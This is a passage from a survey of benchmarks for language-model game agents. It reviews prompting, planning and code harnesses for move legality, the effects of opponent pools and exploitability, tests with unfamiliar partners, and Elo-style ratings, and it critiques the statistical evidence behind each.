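Step-by-step (chain-of-thought) prompting has a model write out its reasoning before it names a move. Costarelli and colleagues compared it with Reasoning via Planning, in which the model also simulates the game. The model predicts the position that would follow from a move, then the positions that could follow from that one, and a tree search uses these predictions to choose a move.

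In GameBench, GPT-4's overall rating was −0.89 with no added method, −0.10 with planning, and 0.16 with step-by-step prompting. Step-by-step prompting also raised GPT-3.5's rating, from −0.48 to 0.06. Costarelli and colleagues suggest that planning did worse than step-by-step prompting because its errors compound. For example, a model that predicts each new position correctly 90% of the time would be right about the position four moves ahead about 66% of the time.

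But it isn't clear that planning did worse. The planning agent has average scores for only six of the nine games. Across those six, it averaged 0.61 per match, compared with 0.55 for step-by-step prompting. The two may not have faced the same opponents.

Duan and colleagues tested step-by-step prompting in GTBench along with two methods that use more computation. Self-consistency has the model reason five times and takes a majority vote of the answers. Tree of thoughts has the model generate several candidate answers and evaluate them itself. Whichever method they used, the models still lost nearly every match to a tree-search opponent in the four games without chance or hidden information.

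When models played against GPT-3.5 Turbo, step-by-step prompting raised Llama-3-70B's average relative advantage from 0.04 to 0.07, left GPT-4's at 0.13, and lowered CodeLlama-34B's from −0.01 to −0.09. These differences are too small to show that added reasoning helps powerful models and can harm weaker ones, as Duan and colleagues concluded. Each average comes from about 500 matches, and if every match ended in a win or a loss, the standard error of the difference between two averages would be about 0.06.

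In 157 turns played by GPT-4 with step-by-step prompting, the most common type of error, at 45%, was a move that didn't carry out the model's own reasonable plan. Such errors limit how much asking for a plan can help.

### What reasoning models changed

Developers now train reasoning models to work through a problem at length before answering, so the models already do much of what these prompts were designed to elicit. This reasoning can raise game scores considerably. When Lou and colleagues ran GPT-5.2 on 16 one-player text games, its average reward rose from 0.635 with reasoning switched off to 0.844 with reasoning set to high, out of a maximum of 1.

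A new framework therefore needs a stronger baseline than it did in 2024. *Porimon* (2026) describes an agent for Pokémon battles that adds game information and memories to the prompt. Its tests use GPT-5.6 Luna for every language-model player, so differences between models can't explain the results. But the paper also sets the model's reasoning effort to none to save money. A framework that helps under these conditions may only be replacing reasoning that the model could have done itself.

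### Code that rejects illegal moves

AutoHarness, which Lou and colleagues published in March 2026, has a model write a program that catches its own illegal moves. One of the program's two functions proposes a move, and the other checks whether a given move is legal in a given position.

Gemini 2.5 Flash writes the code. The code then plays ten copies of the game in parallel for up to 1,000 steps, stopping early if it crashes or makes an illegal move. The model receives up to five failed steps with their error messages and revises the code. If the checker approved an illegal move, both the checker and the proposing function need revision, but if it correctly rejected the move, only the proposing function does.

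The system keeps several versions of the code and chooses which to revise next by Thompson sampling, which favours versions with a good record of legal moves but sometimes tries less-tested ones. It stops when every move is legal or time runs out. This took an average of 14.5 rounds, though chess took 64. The researchers removed lists of available moves from the games' text, so the code had to work out the rules instead of copying the list.

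During a match, Gemini 2.5 Flash chooses the moves itself. The code checks each move, and if one is illegal, the harness prompts the model again with a warning.

Lou and colleagues tested this agent in 16 two-player games, with 40 matches per game and each side going first in half of them. It won 56.3% of its matches against Gemini 2.5 Pro, a larger model, and lost 38.2%. The rest were draws. It also won 64.8% of its matches against Gemini 2.5 Flash without the code.

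Gemini 2.5 Pro had no checker, so the result shows that a small model with one can beat a larger model without one. This is useful to anyone choosing a cheap agent, but it doesn't show that the small model is better at strategy. Gemini 2.5 Pro might well win if it had the same code. The smaller model also came out ahead in only nine of the 16 games.

### How much of the gain is legality?

Across 16 one-player games, the code raised Gemini 2.5 Flash's average reward from 0.673 to 0.745, a gain of 0.072. In the eight games where at least 99% of the model's moves were legal without the code, the average gain was only 0.011, compared with 0.133 in the other eight. Peg Jump and Rush Hour account for two thirds of the total gain. They are also the games in which the model broke the rules most often without the code, with only 68% and 82% of its moves legal.

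Most of the gain in one-player games therefore seems to come from agents making more legal moves. Some of the remaining differences are probably noise, since each agent played each game only 20 times. In Bandit, for example, the reward fell by 0.19 when the researchers added the code, even though nearly all moves were legal with and without it.

This split may not apply to the two-player games, where avoiding an early forfeit also gives a good strategy more time to work. Giving Gemini 2.5 Pro the same checker would test this directly.

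Lou and colleagues also tried having the code choose every move, without a language model during play. They selected this code by the rewards it earned as well as by whether its moves were legal. The code averaged 0.870 in the one-player games, slightly ahead of GPT-5.2's 0.844 with high reasoning. But this lead depends entirely on Peg Jump, where 22% of GPT-5.2's moves were illegal. Without that game, GPT-5.2 leads by 0.872 to 0.861.

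The generated code has a clearer advantage in cost. Once written, it costs almost nothing to run, while the GPT-5.2 experiments cost about $640. The researchers didn't try generating code for two-player games, where it would probably have to search through the opponent's possible replies.

### Adding one layer at a time in Battleship

*How Much Heavy Lifting Can an Agent Harness Do?* (Jung and Son, 2026) splits a harness for Collaborative Battleship into layers and measures the effect of adding each. The player has 40 shots to find 14 hidden ship cells on an 8-by-8 board and can ask up to 15 questions about where the ships are. Some of the information the player receives is wrong.

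The first layer tracks 500 possible arrangements of the ships and fires at the cell most likely to contain a ship. The second plans ahead, scoring each possible shot or question by how much it should narrow down the possibilities. The third, called reflection, makes one of several preset changes to the strategy when the harness's predictions keep failing. These three layers don't use a language model. The fourth can call a small Gemma 4 model to write a change instead of using a preset one, which happened on 4.3% of turns.

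Jung and Son also had language models play without any of these layers. Every player in the table played 54 games:

| Player | Win rate | Questions per game |
|---|---|---|
| Llama-4-Scout alone, no reasoning | 0% | 14.8 |
| GPT-5 nano alone | 29.6% | 12.4 |
| GPT-5 mini alone | 77.8% | 14.2 |
| Belief tracking | 50.0% | 0 |
| Belief tracking and planning | 74.1% | 11.9 |
| With reflection added | 55.6% | 8.0 |
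| With language-model revision added | 53.7% | 8.9 |

Planning brought the largest improvement. The 95% intervals for the first two layers, 37.1–62.9% and 61.1–83.9%, overlap slightly, although Jung and Son write that they don't. The improvement is probably still real, since a direct comparison of 40 wins with 27 gives a p-value of about 0.01, assuming the games are independent.

The cause is less clear, because the belief-tracking player asks no questions and the planning player asks about 12 per game. Jung and Son reply that the planner chooses and times its questions carefully. This may be right, but the experiment has no player that asks as many questions without planning them, so we can't separate the effect of planning from that of the extra information.

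The next layer, reflection, has the same problem. Installing it also changed the rules for asking questions, so the win rate fell to 57.4% when Jung and Son installed it but left it switched off. They acknowledge this. Among the four layered players, the win rate rises and falls mostly with the number of questions, so reflection may have done little harm by itself.

They argue that reflection has real effects that cancel out, because it helped on some boards and hurt on others by similar amounts. But they played each board only three times, so chance could have produced much of this pattern.

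GPT-5 mini won two more games by itself than the planning player did. A hand-built planner looks impressive when compared with Llama-4-Scout but shows no advantage over a reasoning model. The study didn't combine the planner with GPT-5 mini, so the two together might still do better than either alone. This version of Battleship also has no opponent with its own plans, so the results may not apply to games in which the opponent reacts.

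### Predicting the opponent

The best-known tests of opponent modelling are in Pokémon. *PokeLLMon* (2024) adds the battle history and retrieved facts about Pokémon to its agent's prompt, and describes the agent as reaching human parity. The agent won 49% of its battles on a public ranking ladder, but this is weak evidence of parity because the ladder matches players of similar strength. *Human-Level Competitive Pokémon via Scalable Offline Reinforcement Learning with Transformers* (2025) points out that any player not well below human level should expect to win about half of their battles there.

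A later agent, PokéChamp, also predicts the opponent's decisions, searches a few moves ahead and estimates how good the resulting positions are. It won 76% of its battles against PokéLLMon. Playing a fixed opponent is a much better test than counting ladder wins. But PokéChamp's prompts also include calculations of how much damage each move would do, so the result doesn't show how much predicting the opponent's decisions contributed.

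*PillagerBench* (2025) tests opponent modelling in team contests in Minecraft. Its agent, TactiCrafter, maintains one model of cause and effect in the game and another of the opposing team. TactiCrafter won 46% of its matches, compared with 42% for a baseline that used step-by-step prompting and 15% for random play. Step-by-step prompting therefore accounts for 27 of the 31 percentage points that separate TactiCrafter from random play. Each agent would have to play about 1,200 matches for the remaining four-point difference to be two standard errors above zero.

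TactiCrafter also did better with GPT-4o than with o3-mini, a reasoning model. A framework that suits one kind of model may hinder another.

### Several models working together

A framework can also divide the work among several copies of a model. Zhu, Du and colleagues (2025), in *MultiAgentBench*, compared four ways to organize them:

- In a star, one planner gives everyone their tasks.
- In a tree, the planner delegates to lower-level planners.
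- In a graph, the agents talk to each other directly.
- In a chain, each agent passes its result to the next.

The graph did best overall and the tree did worst. Zhu and colleagues also tested ways for the planner to decide what to do. When the planner recorded the results it expected and compared them with what happened, the share of milestones achieved increased by 3%. Group discussion came last on every measure.

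*MultiAgentBench* includes bargaining and the hidden-role game Werewolf, but these comparisons used only a task in which agents write a research proposal together. There is little reason to expect the same order in games. Even among the models, GPT-4o-mini scored higher than Llama-3.3-70B on the research task (84.1 to 80.0) but lower in Werewolf (14.1 to 36.3). Open communication among all players could also give away secrets in a hidden-role game.

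Zhu and colleagues report that adding more agents lowered the group's milestone score. Some of this decline may come from the formula. With N agents and M milestones, the score is

(n₁ + n₂ + … + n_N) / (N × M)

where n₁ is the number of milestones the first agent contributed to, and so on. One agent that completes four of five milestones scores 0.8. Four agents that complete one each have achieved the same four milestones, but they score 4/20, or 0.2. The reported rise in coordination from one agent to three has a similar problem, because the communication half of that score is zero when nobody communicates.

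### Comparing methods and libraries under common conditions

A few studies have implemented competing frameworks in one codebase, mostly for tasks other than games. In *MASLab*, Huang, Ye and colleagues (2025) reimplemented more than 20 published methods and checked their outputs against the original code. Their main comparison covers a model answering alone and eleven other methods, on ten benchmarks of mathematics, science, knowledge, medicine and coding.

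Eight of the eleven methods had a higher average than the model alone with Llama-3.3-70B, but only five did with Qwen-2.5-72B, and the best method's advantage fell from 4.7 points to 1.7. The scoring procedure could matter even more. On one mathematics benchmark, the accuracy of one method, AgentVerse, dropped from 79.0% to 25.6% when the researchers replaced a language-model grader with a text-matching rule. The grader agreed with human judgments over 98% of the time, while the best text-matching rule did so only 65% of the time. Many of the answers marked wrong were therefore correct but in an unexpected format.

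In *MASEval*, Emde, Rubinstein and colleagues (2026) tested whether the software library matters when the agents' design stays the same. They built the same designs in smolagents, LangGraph and LlamaIndex and ran each with three models of similar price. Across six kinds of task, the best and worst models in a given library differed by an average of 14.2 points, and the best and worst libraries for a given model differed by 12.4. Emde and colleagues conclude that the choice of library matters about as much as the choice among comparable models.

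Bargaining is the closest of these tasks to a game. Its scores, out of 100, look different from the overall average:

| Model | smolagents | LangGraph | LlamaIndex | Range |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 mini | 91.7 | 93.6 | 90.8 | 2.8 |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 90.2 | 87.1 | 87.1 | 3.1 |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 89.0 | 82.7 | 75.6 | 13.4 |

In the one task that involved bargaining, the library made a large difference only for Gemini 3 Flash, and the models ranked in the same order with all three libraries. The scores come from a language model's grading, not from the value of the deals, so they may not reflect which model bargained most profitably.

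On travel planning, one of the other tasks, Claude Haiku 4.5 led GPT-5 mini 90.4 to 59.8 with the smolagents library but trailed it 59.5 to 71.0 with LlamaIndex. Smolagents requires a tool call at every step, and GPT-5 mini responded by sending the user one clarifying question after another. When it reached the limit of five questions, it misread the error message and retried up to 23 times. A game harness that forces an action at every step could plausibly cause similar loops.

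### Does any gain recur?

In many of these studies, researchers test a framework on the same games they used to build and adjust it. *Can LLMs Improve Their Own Harness?* (Lehmann and Vahdati, 2026) measured how misleading this can be, using ARC-AGI-3, a set of unfamiliar puzzle games without instructions. Agents earn credit for completing levels and lose points for using more actions than people needed.

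In each of 27 runs, a model wrote its own harness, played five development games with it, then revised the code twice using the scores and records of those games. The researchers also tested every version on 20 other games that had no influence on the revisions. Before any revision, the average scores on the two sets were similar, at 26.1 and 24.5. After two revisions, the average had risen by 8.4 points on the development games but only 2.8 on the others (95% interval −1.4 to 7.4), so testing on the development games alone would have overestimated the average improvement threefold.

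These revisions were automatic, and people may do better. Lehmann and Vahdati note that GPT-5.6 Sol scores 38.3 on the public games in a simple harness, while harnesses built with human guidance have reached 100. This is strong evidence that a framework can help a current model greatly. But the designers could study those games, so we can't infer from the perfect score how well the harnesses would do on new ones.

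Harnesses and search methods both give uneven results across competitive games. In the board-game study by Zhang and colleagues, switching from OpenCode to Qwen Code helped Qwen3.8-Max most in The Castles of Burgundy and hurt it most in Ark Nova. The study's tree-search program outranked 83.3% of its opponents in Brass: Birmingham and none in Wingspan. The exact figures are unreliable because there were so few matches per game, but it is hard to call either Qwen Code or tree search a general improvement in strategy.

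Another common weakness is that the agents being compared make unequal numbers of model calls. Suppose a model chooses between two moves and picks the better one 60% of the time. If it decides five times independently and takes a majority vote, it will pick the better move about 68% of the time, even though each decision is no better than before. If it picks the better move only 40% of the time, voting lowers its success rate to about 32%. A framework that makes five calls per move should therefore have to beat five-way voting, not just a single answer.

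Many frameworks might fail this test. Huang and colleagues found that simple voting with Qwen-2.5-72B had the highest average of the methods in their main comparison. They also found that methods with better results generally used more tokens.

None of these studies shows one framework producing a gain across several competitive games and several models with the same amount of computing. Code that checks for legal moves comes closest on the range of games. With it, Gemini 2.5 Flash beat the plain model in 12 of 16 games. But Lou and colleagues tested the code with only that model, which is now old, and had to generate a separate program for each game. The code should help any model that often breaks the rules, but do little for one that rarely does.

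## How does the choice of opponents change the result?

Lou and colleagues gave an agent code for rejecting illegal moves, and it won more often against Gemini 2.5 Flash than against Gemini 2.5 Pro. Neither result is the agent's general win rate, because a win rate always depends on the opponent pool, the set of players the agent faced. Changing the pool can change which agent has the highest win rate, even if every agent plays exactly as before.

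### The same agents in two pools

Suppose two agents, A and B, play two types of opponent, X and Y:

| | Against X | Against Y | Pool of three X and one Y | Pool of one X and three Y |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 80% | 40% | 70% | 50% |
| B | 50% | 60% | 52.5% | 57.5% |

In the first pool, A wins (3 × 80 + 40)/4 = 70% of its games and leads B by 17.5 points. In the second pool, B leads by 7.5 points. Their ranking switches when X makes up 40% of the pool.

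The choice of opponents can change which of two agents ranks higher when the agents are good at different things. Agent A may be good at punishing careless play, for example, while agent B holds up better against careful play. The ranking can't change this way in a Bradley–Terry model, because the player with the higher strength has the better chance against every opponent.

A pool of opponents can become lopsided without anyone planning it. If agent A does better against agent X than against its other opponents, and a benchmark adds each of X's frequent new versions, A's average win rate rises although A hasn't changed. Researchers who publish the win rate against each opponent let readers recalculate the average for the opponents they care about.

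### The worst possible opponent

Researchers can avoid choosing a pool by measuring a strategy against the opponent that does best against it. The strategy's exploitability is how much more this opponent would get than the value of the game, which is what the opponent would get if both sides played an equilibrium.

If a rock-paper-scissors player plays rock half the time and paper and scissors a quarter of the time each, the best response is to always play paper. With a win worth 1 and a loss −1, an opponent who does this wins half the games and loses a quarter, for an average of 0.5 − 0.25 = 0.25 per game. Always playing rock would average 0, and always playing scissors −0.25. The value of the game is zero, so the player's exploitability is 0.25 per game.

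The same calculation works for Kuhn poker. Suppose the second player follows the equilibrium strategy but always bluffs with the Jack after a check, instead of one time in three. The first player's best response is to check with the Queen or King and then call every bet. This earns the first player an average of 1/6 of a chip per hand, instead of losing 1/18 as in equilibrium. The bluffer's exploitability is therefore 1/6 + 1/18 = 2/9, or about 0.22 chips per hand. Against an equilibrium opponent, however, the bluffer does as well as a player who follows the equilibrium strategy exactly.

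The least exploitable player does not always earn the most. In rock-paper-scissors, someone who plays each option a third of the time has an exploitability of zero but earns zero against everyone, including the player who favours rock. Always playing paper earns 0.25 per game from that player and would come first in a pool full of such players, although its exploitability is 1, the highest possible. In poker, equilibrium players do profit when an opponent makes an outright mistake, such as folding the King, but they still win less than a player who adjusts to the opponent.

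*Do LLMs Know When to Flip a Coin?* (Yang, 2025) tested whether models make this kind of adjustment. In the game, each player has seven horses with speeds from 1 to 7. In each of seven rounds, both players choose an unused horse at the same time, and the faster horse earns a point. Choosing at random among the remaining horses is an equilibrium strategy. The program also offered each model a randomly selected horse, so a model could play randomly without generating the randomness itself.

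The stronger models (GPT-4.1, o4-mini and Gemini 2.5 Flash) played less randomly against weaker models and exploited their predictable habits. Against each other they moved towards random play, especially when the prompt described random play as an equilibrium. A benchmark that scored only closeness to equilibrium would penalize the stronger models for exploiting weaker ones, even though that is the sensible way to play. But each pair played only ten tournaments, and all of these models are now old.

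To calculate exploitability, researchers need to know what the agent would do in every situation, which is feasible for the twelve situations in Kuhn poker but not for full Texas hold'em. Exploitability is also most informative in two-player zero-sum games.

### What else can serve as a reference point?

Most benchmarks compare agents with actual players, and each kind of player has its own weaknesses:

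| Reference point | Main advantage | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|
| Random play | Cheap, and the same in every study | Too weak in most board games, and luck can hide the difference in short card matches |
| Search programs | Adjustable strength | Can beat every model, as in four of GTBench's games |
| Other models | Show who is ahead among current systems | The pool changes as companies release and withdraw models |
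| Copies of the same model | Show how a group of identical agents behaves | Can't show whether the model is stronger than another |
| Humans | Easy for readers to interpret | Expensive, and people vary widely in skill |
| Graded game programs | Fixed steps from weak to strong | The steps may be uneven, and few good programs exist for some games |
| Exact equilibria | A standard that follows from the rules | Available only for small games, and may not punish predictable play |

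Human players are a less precise standard than they seem. GameBench, for example, used a single player as its human reference. Fixed sets of opponents, such as the MindGames reference set and StarSkirmish's twelve bots, are easier to reuse. The most systematic attempt at a standard sorts programs into levels.

### A ladder of game programs

Li, Lu and colleagues (2026), in *BotzoneBench*, object to rankings that depend on which models are available. They also point out that the number of pairings in a round robin grows with the square of the number of models. Twelve models make 66 pairs, and a thirteenth adds 12 more. If the opponents are fixed, each new model plays only the same programs that earlier models played.

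The programs come from Botzone, an online platform where users have uploaded more than 213,000 game-playing bots. Level 0 is random play. For each higher level, Li and colleagues used Botzone's ratings and looked for bots that typically won 70% to 90% of their games against the level below. Where they could, they picked four bots per level that used different methods, such as hand-written rules, search and reinforcement learning. This variety matters because the ladder is itself a pool of opponents, and a model might beat a single bot by finding one flaw in it.

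A model starts at level 0 and advances whenever it wins at least 50% of its decisive games, ignoring draws. Above level 0, it usually plays 32 games per level in games without hidden information and 64 in the others. Both sides play from the same seats, and the random seeds are the same for every model. These are the levels at which five large models stopped, in five of the eight games:

| Model | Gomoku | Reversi | Chess | Texas hold'em | Mahjong |
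|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3 Pro Preview | 5 | 4 | 1 | Passed all | 3 |
| GPT-5.2 | 3 | 1 | 2 | 1 | 2 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 3 | 2 | 1 | 2 | 2 |
| DeepSeek-3.2 | 3 | 2 | 1 | 2 | 2 |
| Qwen3-235B | 3 | 2 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| Top of the ladder | 6 | 6 | 4 | 3 | 4 |

Gemini's lead in Gomoku (five in a row) and Reversi is convincing. At level 3, it won 28 of 31 completed Gomoku games, while none of the other four agents won more than 14 of 32. It won 19 of 32 at level 4 and 4 of 32 at level 5. Li and colleagues list the level 5 result as 25.0% in their main table, where the percentages labelled as win rates are twice the actual win rates.

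The 50% rule put Gemini at the top of the hold'em ladder and GPT-5.2 at the bottom, although the difference between their records is well within the range of luck. Gemini won 32 matches and lost 28 at level 1, split 64 matches evenly at level 2, and won 32 and lost 30 at level 3. GPT-5.2 won 30 and lost 32 at level 1, and would have advanced with one more win and one fewer loss. A player with an even chance in every match would pass all three levels about one time in six, and would fail at the first about 45% of the time.

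Random play also did surprisingly well in hold'em. DeepSeek-3.2 won only 8 of 16 matches against it, probably because each match lasted just 20 hands and the final chip counts alone decided the winner.

In chess, by contrast, the step from the random player to level 1 was too large to show any difference between four of the five models. None of the five lost to the random player, but those four each lost all 32 games at level 1. GPT-5.2 advanced with three wins, one loss and 28 draws, then lost every game at level 2. Li and colleagues acknowledge the large gaps in chess and the shortage of strong hold'em bots.

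They also warn that levels aren't comparable across games. Gemini stopped at level 5 in both Gomoku and Ataxx, a game about capturing territory. But the level 5 bots outrank about 72% of Botzone's ranked programs in Gomoku and only 33% in Ataxx, so an average level across games would mean very little.

### Generated games and exact equilibria

In *GENSTRAT*, Shadarevian, Ghods and colleagues (2026) tried several of these reference points on the same models. Their program generates two-player zero-sum betting games that resemble Kuhn poker but have many more features. In one game, each player gets three cards from an eight-card deck and can sometimes look at one of the opponent's cards. A hand scores the sum of its ranks, plus 3 for a pair of Jacks and minus 3 for each King. A model can't have memorized the solution to such a game, though it can use general knowledge of betting.

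The researchers tried 12,351 random seeds and kept 2,000 games. They rejected games that failed basic checks, such as those where one seat won more than 65% of decided deals under random play. From the rest they chose 50 games that differed as much as possible in complexity. Twelve models then played 40,412 matches against each other. Each match was a single deal, and each pair of models played every deal twice with the seats swapped. The models had no memory of earlier deals and no information about their opponent's identity.

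Shadarevian and colleagues rated each model by its chip margin (its own gain minus its opponent's), adjusted for the strength of its opponents. GPT-6 Astra had the highest rating, at +0.72 chips per game, but its 95% interval of 0.52 to 0.94 overlapped those of several other models. GPT-5.4 had +0.64, and Llama 3.3 70B came last with −2.56.

Reversals like the one between A and B seem to be uncommon in this tournament. Of the 47 pairs of models that met, 41 had a head-to-head result that matched the overall ranking, and none of the six exceptions was statistically significant. This is good evidence about one-deal betting games between language models, but weaker evidence about longer matches, in which a player could learn an opponent's habits.

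The researchers could calculate exact equilibria for 27 of the 50 games. Ten models played both seats against these equilibrium strategies in 1,080 matches. The five leading models lost an average of 0.004 chips per deal, with a 95% interval from a loss of 0.24 to a gain of 0.28. The three weakest models lost an average of 0.88 chips per deal. GPT-6 Astra chose a move with no expected loss in 99.1% of its decisions.

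Breaking even in this test doesn't prove that a model plays an equilibrium strategy. The Kuhn poker player who always bluffs with the Jack would also break even, and so would someone who always plays rock against an opponent choosing at random. The strongest models almost always gave the same answer in the same situation, where an equilibrium strategy would often choose at random between moves. Shadarevian and colleagues estimated that an opponent who knew these habits could gain only about 0.06 chips per deal from the top models and 0.13 from the weakest. But they held a model's other moves at equilibrium, so their estimate may understate what an opponent could win by exploiting all its habits together.

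The solved games are also easier than the rest. Only two of the 16 games in the hardest third had solutions to score decisions against. The ranking also held up on newly generated games, but that doesn't show how models do against a perfect opponent.

Another test used fixed programs as opponents. Claude Sonnet 4.6, Gemini 3.1 Pro and Gemma 4 31B each wrote complete strategies for both seats of 20 games. Five models played against these programs with the opponent's strategy described in the prompt, and three of the five also played without the description. Describing the strategy raised results by an average of 0.72 chips per game, with a 95% interval of 0.19 to 1.30.

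In five solved games, the researchers could also calculate the best and worst possible responses to each program. They scored the models on a scale from 0 for the worst response to 1 for the best:

| Model | Strategy disclosed | Strategy hidden |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.4 | 1.02 | 0.81 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 1.01 | 0.71 |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 0.53 | 0.53 |

Scores slightly above 1 come from sampling error. GPT-5.4 and Claude Sonnet 4.6 exploited the opponent's strategy about as well as possible when it was described to them. Llama scored 0.53 with and without the description, which is only slightly better than random play. On the same scale, a player choosing at random against someone who always plays rock would score 0.5.

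Models with higher tournament ratings also did better against the programs, by about one chip for each extra chip of rating, whether or not they knew the program's strategy. So ratings earned against language models helped predict results against a different kind of opponent, though not a completely different one, since language models had written the programs. The estimate for hidden strategies is imprecise because only three models played under that condition.

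### Playing with unfamiliar partners

In mixed-motive games, good play depends even more on the other players. For example, suppose two drivers approach each other and each chooses left or right. An agent that always chooses left will never crash when it meets a copy of itself, but it will crash every time it meets an agent that always chooses right. Both agents would get perfect scores playing with copies of themselves, so that test can't show whether either can adapt.

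*Scalable Evaluation of Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning with Melting Pot* (Leibo, Duéñez-Guzmán and colleagues, 2021) presents a test for this problem. The agents were neural networks trained by trial and error to play games, not language models. Each test scenario puts the agents in a familiar environment with unfamiliar players, called the background population. The agents can practise in the environment without limit, as *Melting Pot 2.0* (2022) also specifies, but they never encounter the background players before the test.

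The tests come in three forms. In resident mode, the tested agents outnumber the background players, which shows whether the agents keep cooperating when a few unfamiliar players join. In visitor mode, the background players are the majority, and a tested agent may have to recognize and follow their conventions. In universalization, every player is a copy of the same agent, which can reveal agents that rely on others to do a necessary job.

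In one environment, Clean Up, players harvest berries beside a river. The berries stop growing if the river gets too dirty, but a player who cleans it loses harvesting time. The background population includes some players trained to clean only when others are cleaning. An agent that never cleans could do well among players who always clean, but badly among players who clean only when others do.

Leibo and colleagues found that good results with training partners could be misleading. In two coordination games, agents trained to maximize the group's total reward did about as well in training as agents trained to maximize their own. With unfamiliar players, the group-reward agents' scores fell much closer to those of random play, because they had learned only to cooperate and uncooperative players took advantage of them. But in the game Clean Up, only agents trained for the group's reward learned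 to do significantly better than random play.

The main score counts only the tested agents' rewards. Leibo and colleagues suggest also measuring how the background players do, since an agent could succeed at their expense. On average, the background players earned more when they played with agents trained to maximize the group's reward.

The organizers of a 2023 competition, described in *Melting Pot Contest*, used this design to test how well agents cooperate with new partners. In *Beyond the high score*, Tešić, Zhao and colleagues (2025) later analysed the results of the competition's 23 teams on 51 unseen scenarios. Top entries were more likely to score well in scenarios that didn't require cooperative abilities, and some lower-scoring entries seemed to be better at cooperation. The winner used fixed rules written for particular environments. If agents can score well without cooperating,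 then testing them with unfamiliar partners isn't enough to measure cooperation.

Smith, Abdulhai and colleagues (2025) applied a similar design to language models in *Evaluating Generalization Capabilities of LLM-Based Agents in Mixed-Motive Scenarios Using Concordia*. In their 2024 contest, agents haggled over fruit, chose a pub with friends, decided whether to join a strike, negotiated an alliance between villages, and played social dilemmas on a reality show. A language model acted as game master and determined what happened after each action. The contest had 197 participants, and 25 teams submitted final agents. All agents had to use the same small model, Gemma 2 with 9 billion parameters, so the contest compared harnesses.

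The teams developed their agents on public scenarios, and the organizers tested them on 14 others with new background players. The average score was 0.426 on a scale from 0, the theoretical minimum, to 1, the maximum. Only five agents did significantly better than the organizers' baseline, called the rational agent. Several participants said their agents had scored much higher on the public scenarios, which suggests they had tuned the agents too closely to those scenarios.

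The five agents with the highest ratings and the baseline then played with each other:

| Agent | Rating with the organizers' players | Rating among the final six |
|---|---|---|
| taehun_cgcal | 1564 (4th) | 1561 (1st) |
| fluffy_fluffyagent | 1577 (2nd) | 1538 (2nd) |
| hgyun_loss_aversion_agent | 1562 (5th) | 1533 (3rd) |
| SSCT_super_agent | 1566 (3rd) | 1476 (4th) |
| rational_agent (baseline) | 1477 (16th) | 1459 (5th) |
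| in2ai_megamind | 1588 (1st) | 1433 (6th) |

When its partners changed, the first-placed agent fell to last, behind a baseline it had led by 111 Elo points. This looks like a real case of the reversal between A and B, but some of the drop may be noise, because the top five were only 26 points apart in the first stage and Smith and colleagues give no uncertainty intervals for these ratings. Three other ranking methods put the same agents in the top three of the final, but they used the same matches, so they can't rule out luck.

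### Can the better reasoner earn less?

All of these contests score agents by what they earn. Liu, Du and colleagues (2025) object in *CHBench* that payoffs can misstate how well a player reasons. In their example, two players each choose A or B. If both choose A, each loses 8 points, and if both choose B, each gains 1. If they choose differently, the one who chose A gets 5 and the other gets nothing. In one equilibrium, both players choose A a third of the time.

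When the first player is naive and chooses at random, a second player who uses the equilibrium strategy averages −1/6, while the naive player averages 2/3. A second player who predicts the naive player's behaviour and makes the best response, which is always to choose B, averages 0.5, while the naive player averages 3. In both cases, the better reasoner earns less than the naive opponent.

The example is correct, but it compares two players who face different opponents, and the naive player benefits from facing a careful one. A fair comparison has each strategy play as the second player against the same naive player. Random play then earns −0.5, the equilibrium strategy −1/6 and the best response 0.5, so payoffs rank the three strategies in the expected order.

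The objection does hold for scores, such as GTBench's relative advantage, that compare a player's payoff with its opponent's in games that aren't zero-sum. The best response would score (0.5 − 3)/(0.5 + 3) = −0.71, while a random player facing another random player would score 0, so random play would look better than the best response.

Liu and colleagues propose estimating how many steps ahead a player reasons. In one version of their method, a level 0 player chooses at random, and a player at each higher level makes the best response to the level below. They had six models play 15 games for 30 rounds each and estimated an average level for each model. A model's level stayed similar across opponents, with a variance below 0.1, while its payoffs varied considerably.

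This stability is unsurprising, because the prompt in the basic version of the experiment contained nothing about the opponent or earlier rounds, so a model had no basis for treating opponents differently. When the prompt included the history of play, DeepSeek's level had a standard deviation of 0.27 across opponents, more than half the gap between the lowest and highest models, which averaged 1.03 and 1.54.

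The ranking also depends on the details of the method. Llama 3.1 70B had the highest level of the six models in the basic experiment (1.13) but came third (0.75) in a version that assumes players respond to a mixture of all lower levels. In the prisoner's dilemma, one of the 15 games, the best response at every level above 0 is to defect, so a model that cooperates will tend to get a low level, whatever its reason for cooperating.

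## How do match results become a ranking, and how sure is it?

Benchmarks usually turn a table of who beat whom into a ranking by giving each player a single number. This works well if one number per player can describe how the players perform against each other and if there are enough matches. Many published rankings don't meet at least one of these conditions.

### From wins to ratings

The Bradley–Terry model, which Costarelli and colleagues used for GameBench, takes a simpler form with a positive strength γᵢ in place of e^βi:

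P(i beats j) = γᵢ / (γᵢ + γⱼ)

A player with strength 3 should therefore beat a player with strength 1 three times in four. A computer searches for the strengths that make the recorded results most likely, usually counting a draw as half a win.

The Elo scale converts each strength γ into a rating R = 400 × log₁₀ γ. A player who leads by D points should win with probability 1/(1 + 10^(−D/400)). Conversely, a win rate of p corresponds to a lead of 400 × log₁₀(p/(1 − p)), so a 55% win rate corresponds to a lead of about 35 points.

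Chess federations have traditionally updated Elo ratings after each tournament or rating period, which suits people whose skill changes. A fixed version of a language model doesn't change, so it makes more sense to estimate its rating from all its games at once. *Schedule, Rank, Profile* (Plomecka, Yan and colleagues, 2026) does this for Kaggle's Game Arena.

Only differences between ratings are meaningful, because adding 500 points to every player's rating leaves all the predictions the same. Each study therefore has to choose its own zero. In the chess results of Doerschuk-Tiberi and colleagues, for models available in February 2026, the weakest model has 0 and Claude Sonnet 4.5 has 189. In the chess results that Plomecka and colleagues published in November, Claude Sonnet 4.5 is the weakest, so it has 0. Gemini 3 Flash Preview has 1297 in the first list and 1215 in the second, while o3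 has 1009 and 931. Neither model necessarily played worse in the second, since the gap between them hardly changed (288 and 284 points). Ratings from two pools with no players in common can't be compared even in this way.

TrueSkill, which Microsoft developed for online games, handles matches with many players or teams. It describes each player's skill by an estimate μ and an uncertainty σ. In a match, each player's performance is their skill plus random noise, and the finishing order follows the performances. After the match, the system raises the estimates of players who did better than expected, lowers the others, and usually reduces the uncertainty. It predicts that player 1 finishes ahead of player 2 with probability

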